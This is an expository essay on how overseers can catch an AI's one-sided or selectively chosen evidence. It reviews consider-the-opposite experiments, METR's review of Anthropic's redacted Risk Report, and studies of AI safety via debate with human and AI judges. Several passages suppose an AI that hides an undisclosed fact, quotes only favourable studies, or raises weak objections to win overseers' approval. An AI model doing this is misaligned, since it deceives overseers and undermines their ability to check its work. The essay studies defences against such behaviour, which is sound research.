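An overseer who has no list of possible errors to check can still think about the other side before deciding. This takes almost no effort, and Brenner and colleagues' fourth experiment, in which one short question removed more than half of the readers' lean, suggests that it can help a great deal.

### One question before the forecast

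The participants, 149 Stanford students, each read about two civil cases, one of which was Thornton's lawsuit. They read only the plaintiff's arguments in one case and only the defendant's in the other, and forecast how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

Before forecasting, half of the students answered an extra question, which reminded them that the jurors had read both sides. They rated how strong they expected the arguments they hadn't seen to be, compared with the ones they had seen, on a five-point scale from "much weaker" to "much stronger". They were not asked to come up with any arguments themselves.

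| Case | Group | Forecast after plaintiff's side | Forecast after defendant's side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No question | 15.7 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| 1 | Question first | 13.9 | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 | No question | 10.5 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 2 | Question first | 8.6 | 6.8 | 1.8 |

Brenner and colleagues report an average gap of 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it, a reduction of about 62%. Enke's one-line hint, which also added no information, reduced average neglect by 40%.

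The students gave the other side's case an average rating of 2.8, where 3 means as strong as the side they had read. They apparently believed that the two sides were about evenly matched, but made little use of this belief until somebody asked about it. Brenner and colleagues conclude that the students leaned towards the side they had read mainly because they failed to consider the other side carefully, rather than because they underrated it. This is encouraging, because a question is enough to bring a neglected belief to mind.

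The ratings don't settle the matter, though, because a student with no idea how strong the other side was would also have ticked the middle box. Some students may also have moved their forecasts towards 10 votes out of 20 simply to be consistent with having just called the two sides equal. Consistency can't explain everything, since in case 2 the question moved readers of the plaintiff's side from 10.5 votes to 8.6, away from an even split.

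A smaller gap also doesn't guarantee better forecasts. The fourth experiment had no group that read both sides to compare against. In the first experiment, people who read both sides of case 2 forecast 10.5 votes, the same number as the Stanford readers of the plaintiff's side who weren't asked the question. The question may therefore have made Stanford readers of that side less accurate, though the comparison is loose because the two groups came from different universities. The gap in the fourth experiment was also unusually large to begin with. The same two cases had produced an average gap of only 3.6 votes in the first experiment.

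The reported tests have 81 degrees of freedom, which would fit about 85 participants rather than 149, and Brenner and colleagues don't explain the difference. The effect is still highly significant (p < 0.001).

After forecasting, the students who had rated the other side predicted how confident they would have been if they had seen both sides. Sixty per cent expected to be more confident, 15% equally confident and 25% less confident. The majority were right in principle, since more information should make a forecast more certain. But in the earlier experiments, people who saw both sides were slightly less confident than people who saw one. Brenner and colleagues report no uncertainty ranges for the fourth experiment, so we don't know whether being asked to rate the other side made people more cautious as well as less biased.

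### Writing down reasons against your own answer

Brenner and colleagues suggested that thinking of specific opposing arguments might work even better than rating the other side's strength. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had tried something similar with people's confidence in their own answers in *Reasons for Confidence*. They gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. They answered ten questions in the ordinary way, then ten more after listing every reason they could find for and against each answer.

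Without listing reasons, they gave an average probability of 72% and were right 63% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points. After listing reasons, they gave an average of 70% and were right 67% of the time, which cut their overconfidence to 3 points.

Listing every reason took about three minutes a question. In a second experiment, 200 volunteers tried a shortcut. They chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. The table compares each group with its own earlier answers. The calibration score is the average squared difference between the probabilities people stated and how often they were right, so zero is perfect.

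| What people wrote | Overconfidence, before and after (points) | Calibration score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One reason for | 9.8, 9.4 | 0.020, 0.018 |
| One reason against | 7.4, 5.2 | 0.015, 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7, 5.7 | 0.012, 0.006 |

The only statistically significant improvement was in the calibration of people who wrote a reason against their answer. Koriat and colleagues conclude from this that only contrary reasons help. But the calibration score of people who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it also improved by 0.006, so the experiment is only weak evidence that adding a supporting reason removes the benefit. Another 44 people, who wrote a reason for each possible answer before choosing, showed no improvement.

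People found contrary reasons hard to produce. Eleven of the 66 volunteers in that group wrote only or mostly supporting reasons instead, and Koriat and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. (The improvement remained significant when they were included.)

Thinking of contrary reasons also seems to reduce bias more than trying to be fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that several biases arise because people don't consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on new evidence about social issues and one on impressions of personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. The method can also help experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), gave car experts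 a suggested price before they valued a used car. The suggestion swayed them less if they first listed arguments against it.

None of these participants faced an advocate who had chosen what to show them. Koriat and colleagues' first experiment also had a less encouraging result. People rated the strength of each of their reasons, and their confidence rose with the total strength of the reasons for the answer they chose (a correlation of 0.56). Their confidence was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against that answer (0.00) or for the other one (0.03). Listing reasons made people less confident overall, but a strong contrary reason lowered their confidence no more than a weak one.

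### Why an overseer needs more than general doubt

General doubt can be enough for someone forecasting a jury's vote, because everyone who reads only one side leans in a predictable direction. But an overseer has to doubt the AI's wrong answers more than its right ones.

Suppose again that an AI answers 1,000 two-choice questions and gets 900 right. An overseer who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time. A reminder makes the overseer more doubtful, so they choose the other answer to one question in five, whether or not the AI is right. They correct 20 of the 100 errors but reject 180 right answers, and their accuracy falls to 74%. The overseer would do better to investigate when in doubt, but then they need to know where to look.

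Brenner and colleagues' question helped readers who could already predict most of the missing arguments from the background. But if the AI has found a large undisclosed loan and left it out of its report, the overseer of the company accounts can't discover the loan by thinking about the other side. The overseer may even try to think of an objection, fail, and conclude that there isn't one.

The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study did ask for contrary evidence, but they couldn't tell whether an adviser who produced none was hiding any. Overseers in this position need the missing evidence itself, or reliable information about it.

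### Asking the AI for the case against its own answer

An overseer can ask the AI for the best case against its own answer. If the AI is capable and honest, this supplies arguments that the overseer could not have thought of.

Asking for the other side can correct the trusting reader's mistake in the earlier example, where the advocate has ten facts, each of which favours the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Suppose the reader asks for three facts against the claim as well as three for it. The ten facts include at least three of each kind with probability 0.82, whether the claim is true or false, so seeing three of each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the correct belief is 50%. The trusting reader, who reached 77% after seeing only the favourable facts, now also reaches 50%, because the two sets cancel out, and doesn't have to calculate what was missing.

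But the six facts haven't told anyone whether the claim is true. The useful cases are those in which the advocate can't find three facts on one side. If there are really no more than two facts against the claim, the likelihood ratio is

0.167 / 0.012 = 13.6,

and the reader should be 93% sure that it is true. Unfortunately, the reader has only the advocate's word that there were no more. An AI trying to win approval could always report finding just two.

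An AI asked for the other side could also pick weak objections and answer them. O'Keefe's review of persuasion research found that messages that raise and rebut opposing arguments are slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones, so the request could make a misleading AI more convincing. The AI could do this unintentionally. When Koriat and colleagues asked people for one reason on each side, the contrary reason often only qualified the supporting one, even though these people had nobody to persuade.

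### Asking the AI how it chose its evidence

The overseer can also ask the AI how it selected what it presented. A useful answer would be that it found 50 studies of a treatment, that 30 showed no benefit, and that it quoted the three with the largest effects. The overseer would then know the size of the pool and the rule used to select from it, which the careful reader also needed.

Such an answer should help more than a reminder, because in López-Pérez and colleagues' urn experiment, only the people who knew the exact rule were right on average. It may still not be enough, because the receivers in Farina and colleagues' study knew how many balls the sender had and still trusted the evidence too much.

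The bigger difficulty is checking the answer, because the AI's account of how it chose could also leave something out. If software records every search the AI runs and every document it opens, somebody can compare that record with the account. The record would show that the AI opened the 30 unfavourable studies, but not why it didn't quote them. An AI could also comply fully with a rule to list its sources and still choose what to emphasise, as with mandatory disclosure in the urn game.

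### Letting an outsider see what is missing

Someone the overseer trusts could review the withheld material. The clearest recent example involves a company's case for its own safety rather than an AI's case for an answer. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The public version left out some material from the internal one.

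METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public could have thought hard about the other side without guessing those examples.

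Another omission concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence could be true and still mislead readers about how close the company was to a factor of two.

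Anthropic withholds material because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. This arrangement can provide a credible statement that nothing important is missing, which no document can. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement is informative partly because METR doesn't always make it.

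METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR acknowledged that the redactions leave readers depending too heavily on METR's conclusions, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. With an outside assessment like this, readers have to trust the assessor instead of trusting the company directly.

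The company can also influence what the outsider publishes. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review. A favourable review counts for less when the company could have blocked an unfavourable one, but criticism that appears despite the right to veto doesn't need this discount. The October review was also based solely on the internal report, so METR could not have noticed anything that Anthropic had left out of that report as well.

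Checking an AI in this way would be harder. METR could look for differences between two versions of one document, but an AI that leaves a fact out of its answer doesn't usually write a fuller version first. The outsider would have to go through what the AI had read and recognise what mattered. An experienced accountant could do this for ten years of company accounts, given enough time. When the material is too long or too difficult for any person to review, the outsider would have to be another AI.

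## The view that the overseer needs an opposing advocate

An overseer can ask a second AI to review the first one's evidence neutrally or to argue for the opposite answer. The argument for the second option is that an opponent has a reason to look hard for whatever the first AI left out. In the custody dispute, the listener doesn't have to imagine the mother's arguments if she is there to make them.

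### When opposed interests inform a naive audience

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between interested parties leads a decision-maker to the choice that the full facts support. A sceptical decision-maker who knows what the parties want and what they could show may not need competition, because he can infer the facts from their silence, as in the example of the five sellers. Milgrom and Roberts show that competition can protect even somebody who believes what he hears and infers nothing from what is missing, provided that the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

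Suppose a court has to decide how many nights a week a child will spend with her father, and the full facts support three. The father wants more nights and the mother wants fewer, but neither can lie. If the father's evidence has the court leaning toward five, the mother would prefer three and can get it by disclosing all the facts. If her evidence has the court leaning toward one, the father can do the same. Whenever the court is leaning toward a number other than three, one parent would gain from full disclosure, so the court can settle only on three.

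This argument holds only if both parents know the facts and can prove them, and the court has time to hear them all. It also fails if both parents want to hide the same thing. For example, two companies selling similar drugs compete for customers, but neither gains from disclosing a side effect that both drugs share.

#### Why the truth can be cheaper to support

*Naive, Biased, yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) considers a related case in which litigants have to pay for evidence. Each litigant presents only the favourable part, but the jury treats what it sees as a random sample. If both litigants produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, according to the summary in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026).

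In a simple contest, the two selections can cancel out. A jury has to estimate how often a coin lands heads, and the true rate *p* is 75%. The plaintiff gains from a high estimate and the defendant from a low one. Each can flip the coin at a cost *c* per flip, and each shows the jury only the results that help their side. The jury sees *h* heads and *t* tails and naively estimates the rate as *h*/(*h* + *t*).

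A head costs the plaintiff *c*/*p* on average, because not every flip produces one, and a tail costs the defendant *c*/(1 − *p*). Each side keeps buying until one more favourable result is worth no more than it costs. If both have the same amount *V* at stake, this happens when

*Vt*/(*h* + *t*)² = *c*/*p* and *Vh*/(*h* + *t*)² = *c*/(1 − *p*).

Dividing one equation by the other gives *h*/*t* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so the jury's estimate is exactly *p*. For example, if the coin lands heads 75% of the time and each side pays for 40 flips, the plaintiff will have about 30 heads to show and the defendant about 10 tails, so the jury's estimate will be about 30 out of 40, or 75%.

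The jury gets the right answer because the truth makes one side's evidence cheaper to find, but it would get the wrong answer if one side had more at stake. For example, a plaintiff with twice as much to gain as the defendant would buy twice as many flips, and the jury's estimate would rise to 86%.

#### Equal opportunity and equal space

Cao and Sun study an audience that simply averages the evidence it sees, and ask how an institution should divide attention between two opposed advocates. In their example, one study in five gives a value of 9 and the rest give 4, so the true average is 5. If the advocate for a high figure shows only nines, the advocate for a low figure shows only fours, and both fill equal space, the audience arrives at 6.5.

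Cao and Sun propose giving each study its own place in the display, which stays empty if the study's owner withholds it. Suppose each advocate owns 100 studies. The first fills 20 places with nines, the second fills 80 with fours, and the average is

(20 × 9 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 5.

Both advocates had the same opportunity to speak, but one had less to say. In the version that led to 6.5, the first advocate could fill the space left by the 80 missing studies with the 20 good ones, so the rarity of nines no longer mattered.

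Equal opportunity gives the right answer here because both advocates' studies come from the same population. Nines are four times as far from the true average as fours but only a quarter as common, so the two sides balance out. If the advocates draw on different populations, one side's favourable studies may have a larger combined effect, given how common they are and how far they lie from the truth. Cao and Sun show that this side should get less than half of the attention. The rule also requires somebody to register the studies before anyone knows the results. An AI that can search a whole literature and choose what to quote is like the advocate who can move space around freely.

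### Debate between two AIs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using opposed advocates to supervise AI in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two AIs give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the AIs by having them play this game against copies of themselves and rewarding the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks.

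The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A dishonest AI has to keep a false story consistent under attack, while its opponent needs to find and point out only one flaw. If the hypothesis is right, training AIs to win debates should also train them to tell the truth.

One-sided evidence may contain no lie for an opponent to expose. Checking every statement in the father's speech will confirm that he earns more than the mother. To answer him, she has to add that she has more time for the child. An opponent therefore has to know the missing fact, see that it matters, and have a chance to present it. The judge can disregard a statement once the opponent has shown it to be false, but still has to weigh two true statements that support opposite conclusions.

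An opponent also lets the overseer learn more from what goes unsaid. The listener learns nothing about the mother's strengths when the father leaves them out, but if she doesn't mention any either, that suggests there is little to say. Similarly, if a capable AI has every reason to find a flaw in the company accounts and fails to, the overseer gains evidence that the accounts are sound, which the first AI could not have provided on its own.

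*AI Safety via Debate* includes a small experiment in which neither side could lie. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Two AIs argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal real pixels from the image. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. It did better with the chosen pixels even though it treated them as if they were random. An AI defending the right digit could reveal pixels that ruled out the other digit.

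### Three facts on each side

The earlier example with ten facts shows what a second advocate can and can't fix. Three favourable facts took the trusting reader to 77%. If a second advocate shows three unfavourable ones, the two sets cancel out and the reader returns to 50%, just as when one AI supplied both sets. Someone who knows how both advocates chose their facts should also arrive at 50%.

But 50% is correct only given the facts the reader has seen. Suppose that three of the ten facts favour the claim and seven count against it. A reader who saw all ten would put the probability at 16%. The second advocate has four more unfavourable facts but no room to present them, so the reader stays at 50%. This is false balance: giving both sides equal space makes the evidence look evenly divided when it is not.

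False balance is common in this example. When the ten facts include at least three of each kind, they split five to five only about a quarter of the time. In 31% of these cases the split is seven to three, one way or the other, and a reader who saw all ten facts would then be 84% sure of the answer.

The next table shows how often readers would pick the right answer if they chose whichever seemed more likely and tossed a coin when they were at 50%.

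| | One advocate, three facts | Two advocates, three facts each | All ten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 50% | 58% | 73% |
| Careful reader | 58% | 58% | 73% |

With a second advocate, the trusting reader is as accurate as the careful one, without having to work out what is missing. The careful reader doesn't become more accurate, but can be confident more often. With two advocates, one side fails to find three facts in 18% of cases, and the reader can then be 93% sure that the other side is right. With one advocate, the advocate falls short in only 9% of cases.

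Neither reader gets close to 73%, because most of the ten facts never appear. If each advocate could show five facts, the side with more evidence would always have more to show, and even the trusting reader would be right 73% of the time. With fifty facts to choose from, however, both advocates would nearly always have five to show, and the evidence would look balanced. Milgrom and Roberts's argument therefore requires an audience that can take in everything. The mother in their example could correct the court because she had time to present the whole record, not just her three best points.

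### Judges who heard people argue both sides

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested debate with people as the advocates, because the AI models of the time argued poorly. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. As in Khan and colleagues' later study, the questions were about short science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per round, including 250 of quotation that the software verified. A lone consultant could write twice as much, so that the judge had the same amount to read either way. The judge could question the advocates and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

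Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). With two advocates, they also needed fewer rounds (2.7 on average compared with 4.0) and saw less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to quote more because judges wouldn't believe their claims otherwise. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent can't answer it.

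The comparison wasn't a clean experiment. Debates began in February 2023 but consultancies only in June, and the participants changed over those months. The significance test also treats every session as independent, although the same few people judged many of them.

The researchers' reading of the wrong verdicts bears more directly on missing evidence. In 52% of the wrong consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Debates largely solved that problem, but in 46% of the wrong debates, the debater defending the right answer hadn't used important evidence when it was needed. There were only about 25 wrong verdicts of each kind, so these percentages are rough. Still, they fit the idea that an opponent has to supply the missing evidence, which even skilled debaters who had the whole story often failed to do.

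AI opponents helped judges less than human ones did. With GPT-4 arguing, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so judges had less need of an opponent to catch it. Models have improved a great deal since then. Only a year later, human judges in a study by Khan and colleagues did better with two opposing AIs than with one AI.

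Michael and colleagues compare debate with adversarial trials, in which each side's lawyer argues as hard as the rules allow so that the court hears the best evidence for both. Critics of these trials say that the better-funded or more skilful side has an advantage, and that lawyers can keep evidence secret to surprise each other. Using two copies of one AI would remove differences in skill and access. Some countries instead have a neutral magistrate investigate the case and present the evidence. An AI could play this role only if its developers could already train it to seek the truth, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

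### When the AI is usually right

Assigned consultants are wrong half the time, but an overseer's usual adviser is mostly right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether hearing both sides helps when the adviser is mostly right. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could discuss every question with an AI that they knew was usually but not always right. The AI's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read an argument by the AI for each possible answer.

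Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the AI. On average, people who hadn't read them moved towards the AI's answer enough to take someone from 50% to 83%, while people who had read them moved only enough to take someone from 50% to 74%. Those who had read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions where the AI was wrong (p < 0.001), although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with AI judges.

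Overall accuracy did not clearly improve. People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, and the planned test for a greater improvement did not detect one. Accepting every answer from the AI would have done at least as well, because the AI was right 75% of the time. People's probability estimates were slightly worse after reading both arguments, probably because doubting an AI that is right three times out of four usually makes an estimate worse.

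The same AI wrote both arguments, and neither replied to the other, so the study tested something between asking an AI for the case against its own answer and having a separate opponent argue against it. An AI with a reason to win might have made a better case for the unpopular answer. The AI also changed its position in some conversations. Recchia and colleagues found that in 20 of the 72 cases where people got a question right although the AI's original answer was wrong, the AI had supported the right answer during the discussion.

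#### Looking for the other side alone

In Recchia and colleagues' second study, overseers looked for contrary evidence themselves, without an opponent to present it. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

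Researching GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong. This happened even among those who earned an extra $15 for every right answer. Recchia and colleagues think that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if it had little to do with the disputed point. A wrong answer can consist mostly of true statements, so checking them one by one can lead people to trust it more.

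The list of questions didn't help either. People who got it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who didn't. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer scored 73%, so GPT-4's answers hadn't made people noticeably more accurate, though the group is too small for a precise comparison.

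These results suggest that access to the other side isn't enough if the overseer has already heard a persuasive answer and has to find the objections alone. They don't show that an opponent would have found those objections, because nobody in the second study had one.

### The largest recent test with people

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments on debate with 507 people and a much more capable AI, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Participants chose which of two statements was true, read an exchange of three short rounds, and chose again. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people (p = 0.028). Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

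People seem to have followed the consultant whether it was right or wrong. Of the 80 people who heard a consultant, 34 changed their answer, 16 to the right one and 18 to the wrong one. Only 23 of the 92 who read a debate changed their answer, but 19 of them changed to the right one. Confidence rose more with the consultant (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) than with the debate (from 58 to 68). This resembles Brenner and colleagues' finding that people who had read one side were slightly more confident than people who had read both.

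The results from Carro and colleagues do not establish that debate beat consultancy, because they compare each group only with its own earlier answers and report no test of one group against the other. They also ran the two conditions as separate experiments. The debate group ended up 9 percentage points more accurate than the consultancy group, with a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to 24, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The groups also differed in their initial accuracy. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may have been a return to normal.

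Two of the other experiments help to settle whether debate helped at all, because their participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Across all 324 people who did this, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Of those who changed their answer, 58 switched to the right one and 25 to the wrong one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement of about 10 percentage points is smaller than the headline figure, but it no longer depends on a group that started with unusually low accuracy.

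It is still unclear whether debate did better than a single consultant. The combined debate group finished 10 points ahead, but the interval was wide (about −2 to 22), mainly because only 80 people heard a consultant.

These debates also tested lying more than omission. The AI defending the false statement had to deny basic facts, for example arguing that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Its opponent could answer that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976, which is the kind of refutation Irving and colleagues had in mind. An AI that used only true facts would have given its opponent less to attack.

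### A second case or a rebuttal

A debate gives the judge a case for the other answer and lets each side reply to its opponent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) studied these two features separately. They again used stories that the judge couldn't read, with a small AI model as the advocate and a version of GPT-4 as the judge. They had trained the judge on human verdicts, partly because before this training it tended to agree with a lone consultant.

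The study compared four arrangements. In the first, the judge read a case for only one answer. In the second, it scored a case for each answer separately, and the two scores were combined. In the third, called double consultancy, it read both cases together, but neither advocate had seen the other's case. The fourth was a full debate.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One case | 68% |
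| Two cases, read separately | 72% |
| Two cases, read together (double consultancy) | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and a debate therefore arose without either advocate replying to the other. Scoring the second case separately added four points, possibly because it corrects for a judge who is generally too trusting or too sceptical. Reading the cases side by side added three more.

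Rebuttal may not explain even the last two points. When Arnesen and colleagues cut the debates to a single round, in which nobody could reply, the judge was just as accurate. The debaters had trained to win against an opponent, and by the end of training they quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. The advocates in all three consultancy arrangements had trained to persuade a judge on their own, and they quoted 70% less. Training against an opponent may therefore have made the debaters more informative, whether or not they answered each other afterwards.

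This is roughly what we should expect if one-sided evidence misleads people mainly because half of it is missing. A second case supplies the other half even if nobody points out what was wrong with the first. In the study by Gehlbach and colleagues, people who had read only one side also recovered once they read the arguments they had missed, although the second article didn't reply to the first.

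The result might not hold for better debaters. The advocates in Arnesen and colleagues' study were very weak by current standards, and their replies often looked like rebuttals without affecting the judge's decision. The stories were also short enough that an advocate could probably find the important passages without seeing the other side's case. In a large body of evidence, two advocates who never see each other's work may pick unrelated facts. If one AI says that a company's sales are growing and another says that its offices are expensive, both may be right, but the overseer still doesn't know whether the growth came from a single customer who has since left. An opponent who has read the first case can see that the overseer needs to know where the growth came from.

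## When an opponent helps and when it does not

An opponent can help the overseer only if it knows something that the overseer doesn't know but can check. The overseer must also be able to weigh two conflicting cases without becoming more confused. The opponent must be able to find what the first AI left out and have a reason to mention it. Researchers can test these conditions separately, and the results explain much of why debate helps in some experiments and not in others.

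### An objection the judge can check

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. In both, a stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic, which decided whether it agreed with the solution and explained why. In open consultancy, the judge saw only the proposer's solution and argument.

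The judge could see the whole problem and solution, but a critic could still supply missing evidence by working out, for example, an input that makes the program fail.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges on macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. An overseer who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time scores only 47 out of 100. The table shows how much debate improved this score, and how often judges that reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves rather than summarising what the speakers said.

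| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

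In the first three pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often after a debate, and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Once the critic had spoken, these judges also checked less themselves and reported its objection as testimony.

A simple calculation shows why both failures matter. Suppose that a judge working alone is right about 70% of answers, and that a critic is also right about 70% but makes its mistakes independently. They are both right on 49% of answers, both wrong on 9%, and disagree on the other 42%. A judge that can't tell who is right when they disagree has to guess, and ends up right on

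49% + 21% = 70%

of answers, which is no better than before. A judge that can check the critic's reasons and settle every disagreement correctly is right on 91%. If the judge can't check anything, it gains only by deferring to a critic that is more accurate than it is.

The judges that improved seem to have done so mainly by adopting the critic's view. They finished within 3 points of the critic's own score, so they didn't combine the two views to do much better than either.

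#### One objection is enough

Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's first message. Arnesen and colleagues likewise found that most of the benefit of debate came from giving the judge a second case, whether or not anybody replied to it.

But to help, the second case has to address what may be wrong with the first. Elasky and colleagues also added a second consultant, which solved the problem independently and defended its own answer. In one pair this made no clear difference, and in another it lowered the judge's score by 5.6 points. The extra consultant in Arnesen and colleagues' study had to argue for the opposite answer, whereas this one could reach the same answer as the first, in which case the judge still heard no argument for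 the other side.

#### How much the judge needs the help

Debate helps less when the judge already does well without hearing an opponent. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the judge's score after a consultancy rose from 69 to 81. The score after a debate stayed at about 84, so the gain from debate fell from 14 points to 3.

Part of the original gain also came from the judge's instructions, which told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to make its own check. Without these instructions, the smaller judge's score after a consultancy rose from 69 to 77, and the gain from debate fell to 7 points. With the instructions, general doubt had led the judge to some wrong verdicts in debates, because it invented flaws in programs that both speakers had correctly approved. However, the gpt-oss judge did worse without the instructions, partly because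 it gave more verdicts in an unreadable format.

Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability could account for the pattern. The results for the other two pairs also can't rule out gains of about 3 to 5 points. A decisive test of the explanation would vary the critic's advantage with the same judge, then vary the judge's checking with the same critic.

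### Judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also gave debates about science and technology to AI judges, with much less consistent results than for people.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
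| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell from 84% to 77% with a single consultant. Carro and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods.

Most of these judges knew the facts before anyone argued, so a debate could mislead them on more questions than it could help them with. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time, and two equally polished cases lead it to switch its answer on a random 10% of questions. It changes 1.5% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong, so its accuracy falls to 78%. That is close to what happened to Claude Sonnet 4, though other mechanisms could produce the same fall. An overseer that would otherwise be right can end up wrong after hearing the other side if it gives both cases equal weight.

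A judge that hears both sides can also use them to defend what it already believes. In another version, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to judge from a true or a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. After debates, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for judges with the true belief but fell from 13% to 8% for those with the false one. After consultancies, it fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. A single adviser talked some judges out of their starting belief, whether it was true or false, while in a debate each judge heard something that supported its belief.

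This may be partly because the instructions told judges to answer from the assigned point of view unless the debate gave them strong reasons to change. Other models responded differently. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 4% to 20%.

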